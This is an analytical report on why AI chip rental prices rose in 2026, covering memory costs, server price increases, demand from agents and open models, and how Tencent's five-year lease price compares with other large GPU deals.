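Some buyers paid less than the full increase. TrendForce estimated that long-term agreements with price caps covered nearly half of DRAM purchases, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). North American cloud companies ordered more server memory after concluding such agreements, and TrendForce considered these orders the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter. 蘇 (2026) adds in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that the caps kept some suppliers' server memory prices from rising as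 fast as the market.

Nvidia had also signed long-term memory agreements before the shortage, and how much it pays is uncertain. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of $8 per gigabyte of LPDDR5X in the first quarter. Bernstein's figure for the VR200 works out to about $15 per gigabyte, and a July estimate by the Chinese brokerage GF Securities works out to about $22. Rising prices probably explain some of the difference, and Nvidia's markup may explain some too, since the SemiAnalysis figure is what Nvidia pays and the other two may be closer to what its customers pay.

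Samsung and SK hynix, two of the three companies that make nearly all DRAM, raised their 2026 prices for HBM3E, the generation of HBM before HBM4, by close to 20% before the year began. DDR5 prices rose much more, so for much of 2026 the memory attached directly to the GPU was rising in price more slowly than the memory elsewhere in the server.

HBM prices were starting to catch up with those of other DRAM by the end of the year. TrendForce expected average DRAM prices to rise 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter with HBM included, compared with 10% to 15% without it, though a shift towards the newer HBM4 could account for some of the difference. Analysts expect HBM prices to rise much more in 2027. In June Bernstein forecast that HBM4 would rise from about $16.60 per gigabyte to $53. TrendForce later forecast a lower price of $24 to $44 per gigabyte ($3 to $5.50 per gigabit), as EconoTimes'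 *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported in November.

TrendForce also estimates, in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), that DRAM and flash will make up 47% of the large cloud companies' total capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These figures are hard to accept as they stand, because in Bernstein's model memory and storage are about 35% of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack and only about 24% of the cost of a data centre full of these racks. Cloud companies also buy many ordinary servers and storage systems without GPUs, where memory is a larger share of the cost, but those purchases would have to be very large to explain the difference.

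### Two rounds of server price rises

Server makers raised their prices first. SemiAnalysis reported that, from January, they raised AI server prices by significantly more than their component costs had risen. They had reason to expect that memory would cost more by the time they built the machines, and they wanted to protect their margins. The size of the increases is unclear, but they were large enough that some cloud operators delayed or abandoned purchases, which left fewer chips for rent.

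The second round became public on 22 August, when Bloomberg reported that some of Nvidia's biggest customers had been warned of higher prices. The increases were more than 15% "in many cases" and covered systems shipping from early 2027, including Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The size of each increase would depend on the chip's generation and the amount of memory.

The notice came from the companies that build servers under contract for operators such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Tom's Hardware's article the next day begins by attributing it to Nvidia, but Bloomberg's anonymous sources did not, and Nvidia did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. The reason given was the soaring cost of memory chips.

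Nvidia had already reduced the memory per rack, though Bloomberg did not mention it. In June TrendForce found that Nvidia had halved the CPU memory in its Vera Rubin modules. Telecompaper's *Nvidia adjusts Vera CPU design to address memory supply shortfalls* attributes the change to memory makers' preliminary 2027 allocations, which left Nvidia short of low-power DRAM, rather than to weaker demand from Nvidia. Zafar (2026), in *NVIDIA Trims Vera Rubin Memory*, cites GF Securities' figures, in which LPDDR5X falls from about 55 terabytes per rack to 28, while HBM4 stays at 20.7 terabytes.

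GF Securities estimated that halving the LPDDR5X would reduce the cost of this memory from about $1.2m per rack to $586,000. A subheading in Zafar's article says the cuts could reduce the rack's cost by nearly 50%, but a saving of about $600,000 is only around 8% of a $7.8m rack.

It isn't clear whether the increase of more than 15% compares racks with equal amounts of memory. If it compares the old Vera Rubin design with the new one, which has less memory, the true increase is larger than that figure. There is no sign of a similar cut to Grace Blackwell.

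Nvidia may also use less HBM. In *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, Wang (2026) reports that the GPU planned to follow Rubin may use stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve.

### From a gigabyte of memory to the price of a rack

The effect of memory on the final price depends on how much profit each company adds along the way. Each Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes of HBM4, so Bernstein's two prices give the following:

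- At $16.60 per gigabyte, the HBM for one GPU costs about $4,800.
- At $53, it costs about $15,300, or $10,500 more.
- For the 72 GPUs in a rack, the increase is about $755,000.

If Nvidia and the server maker pass on exactly that amount, the price of a $7.8m rack rises by just under 10%, to about $8.55m. But if Nvidia keeps a gross margin of 75%, it has to charge four dollars more for every extra dollar of cost, so the same increase in HBM prices would add about $3m, or 39%. TrendForce's lower forecasts for HBM4 would add only 2% to 7% if passed on at cost.

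A 15% rise on a $7.8m rack is about $1.17m. On Bernstein's forecast, higher HBM prices could account for roughly two-thirds of that, and LPDDR5X and storage could plausibly account for the rest. So memory costs can explain an increase of the size Bloomberg reported without anyone adding extra profit. With TrendForce's HBM prices, the other parts of the rack would have to contribute more. Halving the LPDDR5X would also save enough to offset most of the increase in HBM costs, if Nvidia passed the saving on.

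### Which increases had taken effect by October?

By October, buyers were already paying more for DRAM and flash, and 20% more for HBM3E. Server makers had been charging more since the start of the year. The increase in the August notice applied to later shipments. Oracle was among the operators that Bloomberg named, but the increase should not have affected any hardware it received for Tencent before the end of 2026.

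Nvidia's accounts show little sign of pressure from memory costs before November. Its gross margin was 74.8%, compared with 75.0% in the previous quarter and 73.4% a year earlier. Either its long-term memory agreements were protecting it or it was already charging enough to cover the extra cost.

In August, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lowered the company's expected gross margin for the following year to between 72% and 73%, according to Moriarty's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (2026). In November, Nvidia forecast a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the quarter then under way, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's regulatory filing.

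Moriarty describes Nvidia as absorbing cost increases, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, says it is not. The margins are compatible with either account. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, and memory adds $3 to the cost. If Nvidia keeps the price at $100, its margin falls from 75% to 72%. If it raises the price by $3, its profit in dollars stays the same, but its margin still falls to about 73%. To keep a 75% margin, it would have to charge $112. The lower margin forecast therefore suggests that Nvidia won't add its usual markup to the extra memory cost, but it doesn't show who will pay that cost.

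Memory prices are unlikely to bring server prices back down soon. TrendForce forecasts that conventional DRAM prices will rise 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, with quarterly increases slowing to between zero and 5% by the second half. Compounded, these increases would leave prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier.

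## Why did prices rise?

Rents rose mainly because demand for computing grew faster than the supply of AI chips, even though supply was also growing quickly. The shortage worsened because higher memory prices discouraged some companies from building new capacity and customers kept chips they might otherwise have given up. This explanation fits the spring surge well but fits the second surge, from late August to early November, less well, because by then American companies had almost stopped increasing their spending on AI models.

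### Agents and coding tools

Much of the work rented chips do is processing tokens, or fragments of text. In an ordinary chat, a model reads a question and writes an answer. An AI agent works through a task in many steps. It might open some files, change the code, run it and try again if it fails. At each step the model usually has to process the record of its earlier steps, so one request can use far more tokens than a chat.

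SemiAnalysis considered AI agents the most visible source of new demand in early 2026. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) date the change to December 2025 and use their own firm, SemiAnalysis, as an example. By May, it was using nearly 5 billion tokens per employee per month and spending about 30% as much on tokens as on pay. This is an extreme case, since the firm estimated that it used more than five times as many tokens per employee as Meta.

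Token counts also overstate how much work the chips do. When SemiAnalysis staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model read about 300 tokens for every one it wrote, and it had already processed more than 90% of what it read. Providers can store and reuse the results of that processing, which is why Anthropic charged $0.50 per million reused tokens and $5 per million new ones. An agent that uses a hundred times as many tokens as a chat therefore needs much less than a hundred times the computing power.

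For the second half of the year, the most useful figures come from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses and can see what tens of thousands of American firms pay OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a repost of an article by the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe, gives these changes in spending on tokens:

| Period | Change in spending |
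|---|---|
| July | +42% |
| August and September together | +1.5% |
| October | +1.65% |
| Week to 15 November, against a month earlier | +12% |

The largest 1% of these companies account for about 80% of the spending, and their spending slowed first. Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, thinks many business tasks don't need a smarter model, so once a model is good enough, cutting its price doesn't increase its use much.

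On Ornn's index, the rent for a B200 was $9.07 on 23 November, 48% above late August and 8.8% below its peak on 8 November. Those percentages imply a rent of about $6.10 in late August and $9.95 at the peak. The rent therefore rose by more than 60% from late August to the peak, while Ramp's customers raised their spending by about 3% in roughly the same months.

Falling token prices can partly reconcile the two trends, because demand for chips depends on how many tokens are processed rather than how much customers spend. Anthropic's average price per million tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 between late August and late November, so a company with an unchanged budget could have bought almost twice as many tokens. But AI companies often cut prices after finding ways to get more tokens out of each chip. If that happened here, processing twice as many tokens might have required few extra chips.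 Ramp's figures also leave out consumers, most foreign customers and the computing that AI companies use to train their own models, any of which could have grown faster.

Nvidia's explanation is more optimistic. According to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the cost of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May, and that this had increased use so much that cloud providers had no spare capacity. DoNews labels the item as machine-generated, so the details may be unreliable, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying that cheaper AI increases demand for chips. Ramp's numbers supported that view in July and mid-November, but not in between.

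### Images, video and open models

SemiAnalysis also called image and video generation a major driver of demand early in the year. It named ByteDance's video model, Seedance, and Google's image model, Nano Banana, and pointed out that people usually ask for changes to a picture or clip and generate it again. This explanation is plausible, but SemiAnalysis did not estimate how many chips image and video generation used, and the evidence covers only the spring.

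SemiAnalysis reported a jump in the use of GLM and Kimi K2.5, two Chinese open-weight models (models that anybody can download and run), and partly attributed the long waits for Blackwell chips to them. Open-weight models probably affect chip rents more than their share of AI use would suggest. Claude runs on chips that Anthropic has mostly secured for years ahead, but a start-up that wants to run Kimi has to rent chips itself or pay a company such as Fireworks or Baseten that rents or owns them. The extra demand therefore soon reaches the market where the price indexes get their data. Nishball and colleagues found that the revenue of companies like Fireworks and Baseten was growing very fast in May and that their profit margins were widening.

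Chinese companies also added to demand by renting chips abroad. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to keep 51% of capacity for customers outside China. Nvidia would have little reason to require this unless Chinese customers were taking, or trying to take, about half the capacity at some providers. Downing also reports black-market prices of up to $2.8 million for a rack of B300s.

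The November export rule removed much of this demand, so it is a rough test of how much the demand had mattered. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes Liquid Compute's chief executive as saying that Asian data centres with chips to fill were "trying to broker it into the US". The B300's rent was falling at the time, but the fall had begun in mid-October, about a month before the rule and more than two weeks before the first report of Nvidia's quota. Losing Chinese customers may have deepened the fall but probably didn't start it, unless providers had been warned in advance. The timing fits better for the B200 and H200, whose rents peaked on 8 and 11 November.

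### Revenue and fundraising

AI companies could afford the higher rents because their sales were growing. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion by the end of March and more than $44 billion by 1 May.

Much of that money was spent on chips. Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for a single SpaceX data centre. That is $15 billion a year, about a third of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May.

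Higher profit margins made AI companies less sensitive to rents. Nishball and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% in the first months of 2026. At a 70% margin, the company spends $30 on computing for every $100 of sales. If all its rents rose by half, it would spend $45 and still keep $55, so it would have no reason to turn customers away. At a 38% margin, the same increase would have cut its gross profit from $38 to $7. SemiAnalysis similarly argued that if companies that use AI get five to ten times as much value from it as they pay, rents could rise a long way before those companies cut back.

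Investors' money adds to demand for chips before AI companies make any sales. SemiAnalysis listed fundraising by Anthropic, OpenAI and newer research start-ups among the causes of the shortage, since these companies spend much of what they raise on computing. That demand can disappear if investors lose confidence, as some had by autumn. Parekh reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and $23 billion in September. Borrowers typically use this debt to build data centres, so the drop would reduce the future supply of chips as well as the demand for them.

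### Limits on chip and memory production

Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. In May, Nishball and colleagues expected demand for TSMC's N3 process, one of its most advanced, to exceed its full capacity in the second half of 2026. Factories for DRAM, including HBM, were already running above 90% of capacity. A new factory takes years to build, so neither TSMC nor the DRAM makers could expand capacity quickly.

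The N3 shortage explains only part of the price rise. It mostly affects Vera Rubin and the latest chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, while Blackwell chips use an older TSMC process. The memory shortage affects all of these chips, so it was probably the more important limit during the spring surge, when customers were competing for Blackwells and H100s.

Manufacturers' pricing helps explain why the shortage appeared in rents first. By May, Nishball and colleagues thought that TSMC and Nvidia could have charged much more. They estimated the capital cost of a data centre at $37.40 per watt with GB300 systems and $38.10 with Vera Rubin, a rise of 2% for more than twice the performance per watt. Customers have to queue when a manufacturer charges less than they would pay. Any cloud company that already has its chips can rent them out at the market rate and keep the difference.

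In March, SemiAnalysis found waits for new Blackwell systems stretching into June and July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Anyone who needed chips in April could only compete for those already in use. The pause in rent increases in June fits this timetable, since some of the delayed systems were due to arrive then.

### Power and buildings

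Chips also need data-centre space and electricity. SemiAnalysis equates a 50-megawatt site with about 24,000 GB300 chips, or roughly two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power used by the rest of the building. A million of them would need about two gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. In the spring, SemiAnalysis said AI demand had made data-centre space and gas turbines, which some operators use to generate their own electricity, more expensive, among other things.

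A lack of power probably limited how fast companies could add chips, but it is hard to say how much of the rise in rents this caused, and the evidence is less specific than it is for memory. Project delays and public opposition were slowing American data centres by October, according to a Financial Times article that Parekh quotes. Vera Rubin chips draw up to 2,300 watts each, compared with 1,400 for GB300 chips, so a site with a fixed power supply can hold fewer of them, although they do more work per watt. However, a senior trader at Goldman Sachs wrote in November that the biggest medium-term risk was too much supply, not a lack of power or permits.

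### Delayed projects

When server makers raised their prices in January, some cloud companies slowed or abandoned their plans. A neocloud often agrees a fixed rent with a customer before it has paid for all the equipment. If the servers then cost 20% more, the whole increase comes out of its profit, and a project with a modest expected return may no longer be worth building. SemiAnalysis argues that, as a result, planned capacity never reached the market.

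The cancellations are a doubtful explanation for the price rise in February and March. It takes months to get from ordering servers to renting them out, so most projects that companies cancelled in January wouldn't have been ready by then. The cancellations could have affected those months only where a building was nearly finished, or by convincing owners of existing chips that little competition was coming. They are a better explanation for the shortage later in the spring. SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many projects companies delayed or how large they were.

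Borrowing money for new projects became harder in the autumn. In late September, The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reported that the Federal Reserve had recently raised interest rates and that investors were growing more sceptical. By late November, according to SpaceX资讯, CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to record lows, and the finance arm of the server maker HPE had said it would not lend to specialised AI cloud start-ups, known as neoclouds. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, quotes Elon Musk as saying that lenders had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centres. Musk has an interest in saying so, since his own company competes with the neoclouds and had just borrowed $40 billion for chips, but the fall in debt issuance supports his claim. Tighter credit came too late to have had much effect on rents in 2026, because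 companies had already ordered and financed most of the chips they were installing by then.

### Keeping chips in case they become scarce

A shortage can lead customers to keep chips they aren't using. In spring, customers renting chips on demand could have stopped paying at any time, but SemiAnalysis found that they would not give them up, even after recent price increases. Keeping 64 idle chips for a month at $3 an hour each costs about $138,000, which may be worth paying for a company that expects to need them in six weeks and doubts it could find them again.

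AI labs did the same on a larger scale. They usually get most of their capacity from four- or five-year leases on big new clusters. While they waited for more GB200s and GB300s, they renewed their leases on older H100s and H200s and also rented chips for shorter periods. The labs were probably using these chips rather than hoarding them, but either way the chips never came back on the market for other customers to rent.

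Longer contracts had a similar effect. If a provider's chips are all on one-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, about one-twelfth of them become available each month, compared with one forty-eighth on four-year contracts. New customers then compete for a quarter as many chips at a time, which can push the price up sharply even though the total number of chips is the same. In the spring, SemiAnalysis saw smaller AI companies, which used to sign for one to three years, committing for more than four and agreeing to prepay over 20%.

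By November, according to DoNews, customers were renewing multi-year leases on H100s and H200s at twice the original price. This is believable for the H200, whose rent had more than doubled since January, but hard to believe for most H100s. Feeley notes that SemiAnalysis's composite price for the H100 fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. H100 rents had to more than double from there just to return to their 2023 level, and they rose much less than that in 2026. In the spring, SemiAnalysis found it remarkable that customers were renewing at the same rate as before.

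Subletting has the opposite effect, since it puts spare chips to use. It was still a sign of scarcity in the spring, because a renter will only bother to divide up a cluster if others will pay well for the pieces. SpaceX's deal with Anthropic was similar. According to Constantin, SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays in the links between them and mismatched chips. It rented the site to Anthropic, which could make better use of it.

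SemiAnalysis describes another feedback loop, in which neoclouds that see prices rising order hardware early to avoid paying more later, and their orders push prices up further. This could well have raised server prices and lengthened the queue. Its effect on rents is less certain, because a neocloud that buys chips early will normally want to rent them out early too. Early buying reduces the number of chips for rent only if the chips go to companies that take longer to install them or keep them for their own use.

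### Could dearer parts explain the rise?

Memory prices and chip rents both rose, and older chips offer a way to test whether the first directly caused the second. A company that bought an A100 in 2021 paid for its memory then, so later increases in memory prices don't make the chip more expensive to own. If rents simply followed costs, the A100's rent would have stayed the same.

Digital Citizen (2026) reported in August that A100 rents were rising, but it gave no figure, so the A100 alone is weak evidence. The same reasoning applies to the H100. One-year H100 rents rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, which owners' costs can't explain because many of the H100s in the rental market were two or three years old by 2026.

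The rental price of an old chip depends on what else the customer could get. Someone who can't find or afford a Blackwell will pay more for an H100, and someone who loses out on the H100 may settle for an A100. Higher memory prices could therefore raise the rental price of old chips, but only by discouraging companies from installing new ones or by making owners expect that new supply will be limited.

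Better software could also have raised the rents of old chips. Digital Citizen points out that if a program gets more tokens out of a chip, the chip earns more and the owner can charge more for it. Tests that Nishball and colleagues cite show how large the effect can be. A B300 running DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, processed about 1,000 tokens a second without three software improvements, 8,000 with two of them and 14,000 with all three. At $0.45 per million tokens, roughly what Ramp's customers were paying on average in November, the chip would bring in the following amounts if it were busy all the time:

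| Tokens per second | Tokens per hour | Income per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.6 million | $1.62 |
| 8,000 | 28.8 million | $12.96 |
| 14,000 | 50.4 million | $22.68 |

Real chips sit idle some of the time, and customers may pay less for DeepSeek's tokens than for OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Still, the same chip goes from earning far less than its late-November rent of $10.87 to earning about twice that rent.

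This explanation works less well for the H100. In the same tests, the best GB300 setup processed about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best H100 setup. If both chips were used only to run large models, and a GB300 rented for $12 an hour, an H100 would be worth about $0.70 an hour. It actually rented for about four times that. Some customers must have been using H100s for other work, and SemiAnalysis says H100s can still be the best value for training. Other customers presumably rented them because they couldn't get anything newer.

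### Prices rose while the number of chips grew

Parekh cites a June estimate by JPMorgan that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million new AI chips in 2026, up 61% from 10.1 million in 2025. The newer chips are also faster. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to late October, 110% more than a year earlier. Revenue grew faster than the number of chips because systems have become more expensive and contain more memory, but supply was almost certainly growing.

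Rents rose while companies were installing chips faster than ever, so demand at a given price must also have increased, and by more than supply did. If the supply of chips had shrunk and nothing else had changed, rents would have risen but fewer chips would have been in use. Limits on manufacturing and power, along with delayed projects, explain why supply didn't catch up, but they can't account for the rise in rents without a large increase in demand.

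The total number of chips can grow while the number available to new customers falls. SemiAnalysis found in the spring that AI labs had already taken most of the large clusters then opening, and some chips sit in warehouses or in buildings without power. The shipment figures are therefore strong evidence that total demand grew, but they don't prove that it grew among the smaller companies that rent for a year or less. Those companies may have faced a shortage partly because labs took a larger share.

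In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Musk says that in November rental prices were falling for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters. His claim needs independent support because he has chips to rent out and was answering reports of a glut. But it is consistent with labs still wanting large clusters after smaller customers had found enough chips.

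### Do new models make prices jump?

Tunguz suggests that demand rose because newer models need newer chips. GPT-5.5, for example, can take in more text at once, and Tunguz says only Blackwell chips have enough memory for this. Tunguz also writes that every major model release between September 2025 and April 2026 preceded or coincided with a jump in the B200's price on Ornn's index.

New AI models probably do explain some of the rise in prices, because a much better model attracts more users, and serving them takes more chips. But Tunguz's evidence is a chart with release dates marked on it, and several AI companies were releasing models every few months, so almost any jump in price would come soon after a release. Testing the idea properly would require choosing the releases and a fixed period after each one in advance, then comparing price changes in those periods with changes at other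 times. Tunguz doesn't do this, and concedes that the correlation is imperfect and that changes in supply matter too.

The dates also fit this explanation poorly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, at the end of the six weeks in which the B200's price more than doubled, so people using the model can't have caused that rise. OpenAI might have been renting extra chips to prepare, but large labs get most of their capacity through long leases, and Ornn's index mainly reflects shorter rentals. Tunguz also links the B200's growing premium over the H200 to the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex in February, but the B200 still cost only $2.31 in early March.

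When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the B200's premium was close to its lowest. Agents became much more useful in December, Anthropic's revenue almost tripled in the next quarter, and rents rose sharply in February. New models may well have raised rents gradually, as companies learned what they could do with them, rather than in a jump around each launch. Such a gradual effect would be of little use in predicting next month's price.

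### Is some of the demand artificial?

Sceptics doubt that all this demand reflects a real need for computing. They argue that some of it is hoarding, which ends as soon as buyers stop worrying about shortages, and that some depends on money from the companies that sell the chips. If Nvidia invests in a cloud company or guarantees its rent, and that company then buys Nvidia's chips, the order is weaker evidence of demand than it seems.

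*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, while its headline gives a figure of $390 billion. If the smaller figure is what Nvidia owes suppliers for things like memory and manufacturing, about $150 billion is left for customers. Commitments to suppliers don't create demand for chips, though they do show how much demand Nvidia expects. A sceptic should worry more about the commitments to customers, which on that reading exceed Nvidia's revenue for a whole quarter.

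Published deals can also make demand look larger than it is. SemiAnalysis describes a common arrangement in which a hyperscaler rents a cluster from a neocloud and then rents it out to an AI lab. The hyperscaler's good credit lets the neocloud borrow cheaply. This arrangement produces two contracts for the same chips, so adding up the announced deals counts those chips twice.

Much of AI companies' money comes from ordinary customers. Ramp's figures record what companies paid to use AI, and those companies have no obvious reason to buy tokens for Nvidia's benefit. Anthropic's revenue grew nearly fivefold in four months. Supplier finance might have helped AI companies rent more chips than this revenue alone could pay for, but it doesn't explain the revenue.

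The hoarding argument has stronger support, at least for part of the market. If customers had been using all their chips, a modest fall in rents should not have brought many chips back onto the rental market. But by early December, brokers were describing start-ups that had rented more than they needed, and Anthropic had decided to give up 50,000 H200s. Anthropic may simply have preferred newer chips, but the start-ups seem to have rented the extra chips as a precaution.

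Even if both arguments are right, rents rose for the same reason, because chips that are hoarded or rented with Nvidia's help are just as unavailable to everyone else. The arguments matter more for how long the higher rents can last. A company that rents chips to serve paying customers will still need them when the shortage eases, while one that rented them as a precaution can return them as soon as its contract allows.

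## What price per chip did Tencent agree to, and why was it below the market rate?

The reported terms imply that Tencent agreed to pay about $1.60 per GPU-hour, or $70,000 per chip over five years. That is 43% below the H100 rate in the early coverage, but much of the gap comes from comparing a five-year bulk lease with a short-term rental price. In January 2026, an H100 on a one-year contract cost only about 18 cents an hour more than Tencent's rate.

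The price is much harder to explain if the chips were Blackwells, because $70,000 would barely cover the cost of buying and running one for five years, and Tencent had agreed to pay about $3 an hour for them in 2025. The reported figures best fit H200s leased at a price agreed before rents rose sharply in the spring, though this is an inference from costs and dates.

### From $7 billion to $1.60 an hour

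Tencent agreed to pay $7 billion for 100,000 chips over five years, or $1.598 per GPU-hour. The lease covers 4.38 billion GPU-hours, at 8,760 hours per chip per year. Each chip costs Tencent $14,000 a year, or $70,000 over the whole lease, and about $21,000 of that is due upfront.

Downing estimated that $1.60 is 43% below the standard H100 rate, which implies a standard rate of about $2.80. SemiAnalysis's composite index for the H100 was $2.80 in March, and completed rentals at neoclouds cost almost the same in early October, so Downing's standard rate could have come from either.

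The simple division understates the effective price because Tencent would have paid $2.1 billion at the start, which is like lending it to Oracle and getting it back through lower bills. At 8% interest, repaying that loan in equal monthly instalments over five years would take about $2.56 billion. Adding the other $4.9 billion gives $7.46 billion, or $1.70 per GPU-hour. Changing the interest rate makes little difference, since 5% gives $1.66 and 12% gives $1.76.

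Staged delivery could matter more. Providers rarely switch on 100,000 chips in one day. If the chips arrived steadily over the first year and the whole lease ended on one date, Tencent would have each chip for an average of four and a half years. But if each chip had its own five-year term, staged delivery wouldn't change the average price.

Idle time matters too, because Tencent pays for every hour whether or not it uses the chips.

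| Assumption | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| As reported | $1.60 |
| Prepayment counted at 8% interest | $1.70 |
| Chips arrive over the first year | $1.78 |
| Chips arrive over the first two years | $2.00 |
| Tencent uses 80% of the hours | $2.00 |
| Prepayment and one-year delivery together | $1.93 |
| Prepayment, one-year delivery and 80% use | $2.41 |

Even the last figure is 14% below $2.80. Delays alone would close the gap only if the average chip arrived more than two years into the lease.

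The unadjusted $1.60 is the right figure to compare with the prices in SemiAnalysis's contract survey, which already assume a 25% prepayment. The idle-time adjustment is fair only in a comparison with on-demand rentals, because other customers on fixed contracts also pay for idle hours. On-demand customers can stop paying for idle chips, though many kept renting them in 2026.

### Why an hourly H100 rate is the wrong yardstick

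An on-demand customer can leave at any time, so the provider charges more to cover the hours when a chip is not rented. A five-year contract removes that risk. It also helps the provider borrow, because the provider can show lenders where the repayments will come from.

A five-year price also covers years when the chip will be old. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.80 now and both sides expect the rent to fall by 25% a year, about as fast as one-year contract prices fell between late 2023 and October 2025. The average over five years would be $1.71. A provider who expected this would give up very little by accepting $1.60, particularly with 30% paid upfront. At the start of 2026, most people in the trade did expect rents to fall.

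In the second half of 2023, SemiAnalysis's composite price for the H100 was $6.62, while the midpoint for a one-year contract was just under $3, a 55% discount for commitment. The one-year discount was still 37% in January 2026 but fell to 16% in March. A 43% discount for a five-year commitment would therefore have been unremarkable in January but generous in March.

The fairest comparison would be with other four- and five-year contracts, but there is no public price series for them. The only evidence is a handful of large deals whose terms have leaked or appeared in company filings.

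### What other large customers agreed to pay

| Customer and provider | Chips | Term | Implied price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Oracle | 100,000, type unknown | 5 years | $1.60 |
| Nvidia, Lambda | 10,000, type unknown | not clear | $2.97 if 5 years |
| Tencent, Datasection (Sydney) | probably 10,000 B300s | 3 years | $3.04 |
| Tencent, Datasection (Osaka) | 5,000 B200s | 3 years | $3.09 |
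| OpenAI, Oracle | perhaps 2.2 million | about 5 years | about $3.20 |
| Anthropic, SpaceX | 222,000 to 325,000 | to 2029 | $5.27 to $7.71 |
| Google, SpaceX | 110,000 | 33 months | $11.46 |

The Datasection contracts are the most useful, because the customer is the same and the chips are known. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025), a reposted news article, describes them. In July 2025 Datasection agreed to buy 5,000 B200s for $272 million, backed by a three-year contract worth $406 million. It then signed an $800 million, three-year contract for a site in Sydney, where the first 10,000 B300s would cost $521 million. Datasection would not name its customer, and the contracts run through NowNaw, a Tokyo company.

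The article says the Sydney site will eventually hold tens of thousands of B300s, so the $800 million may cover more than the first 10,000. But the two contracts add up to $1.206 billion and the two purchases to 15,000 chips. Those totals match the Financial Times's description of "more than $1.2bn in contracts" for a significant portion of 15,000 Blackwells, which Zuhair quotes in *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips*. Tencent agreed to pay about $3.06 per GPU-hour if it got all 15,000 chips, and more per GPU-hour if it got fewer.

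Tencent committed about $80,000 per chip to Datasection for three years and $70,000 per chip to Oracle for five. The Datasection contracts include an option to extend for two years. Even if those two years were free, the average would be $1.84 an hour per chip, still above the Oracle rate. Datasection was small, new to the business and bought far fewer chips, so its costs were probably higher than Oracle's, but they are unlikely to have been twice as high.

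Oracle's contract with OpenAI is the closest match in length. *Oracle Shares Tumble on Reported Slim AI Cloud Margins* (Sun, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the contract is worth $300 billion over roughly five years for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. Nobody has published a chip count. At about two kilowatts per chip, SemiAnalysis's figure for GB300s, 4.5 gigawatts would power around 2.2 million chips, and OpenAI would pay about $139,000 for each over the contract. The contract starts in 2027, when Oracle will probably be installing newer chips that use more power, so the same capacity would power fewer chips at a higher price each.

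Comparing the two Oracle contracts by power may be fairer. OpenAI's contract works out at roughly $67,000 per kilowatt over five years. An H100 or H200 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the same rate would be about $93,000 per chip. Tencent's $70,000 is 25% less, a much smaller gap than the one for Blackwells.

The Lambda contract is weaker evidence. Mascarenhas and Gardizy report in *Nvidia to Pay $1.5 Billion to Rent Back Its Own Chips* that Nvidia agreed to rent 10,000 of its own chips from Lambda, a neocloud, for $1.3 billion. That is $130,000 per chip, nearly twice Tencent's figure, but Nvidia also supplies Lambda and may have overpaid to help it.

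The highest price is in Google's deal with SpaceX, under which Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, according to a regulatory filing reported by The Next Web. That is $8,364 per chip per month, seven times Tencent's rate. backlist's *What a 110k-GPU cloud deal implies about GB200 lease rates* gets a similar figure, about $11.50 an hour, and assumes the chips are GB200s.

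Either side can leave Google's deal with 90 days' notice after 31 December, as Constellation Research noted, so Google may have committed to only six months despite the later end date. The price includes general-purpose processors and memory. According to Engadget's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month*, if SpaceX didn't have all the chips ready by September, Google could cancel or, after a month's grace, pay less for a smaller number. SpaceX could charge a lot for this flexibility because it had plenty of spare capacity when others had none.

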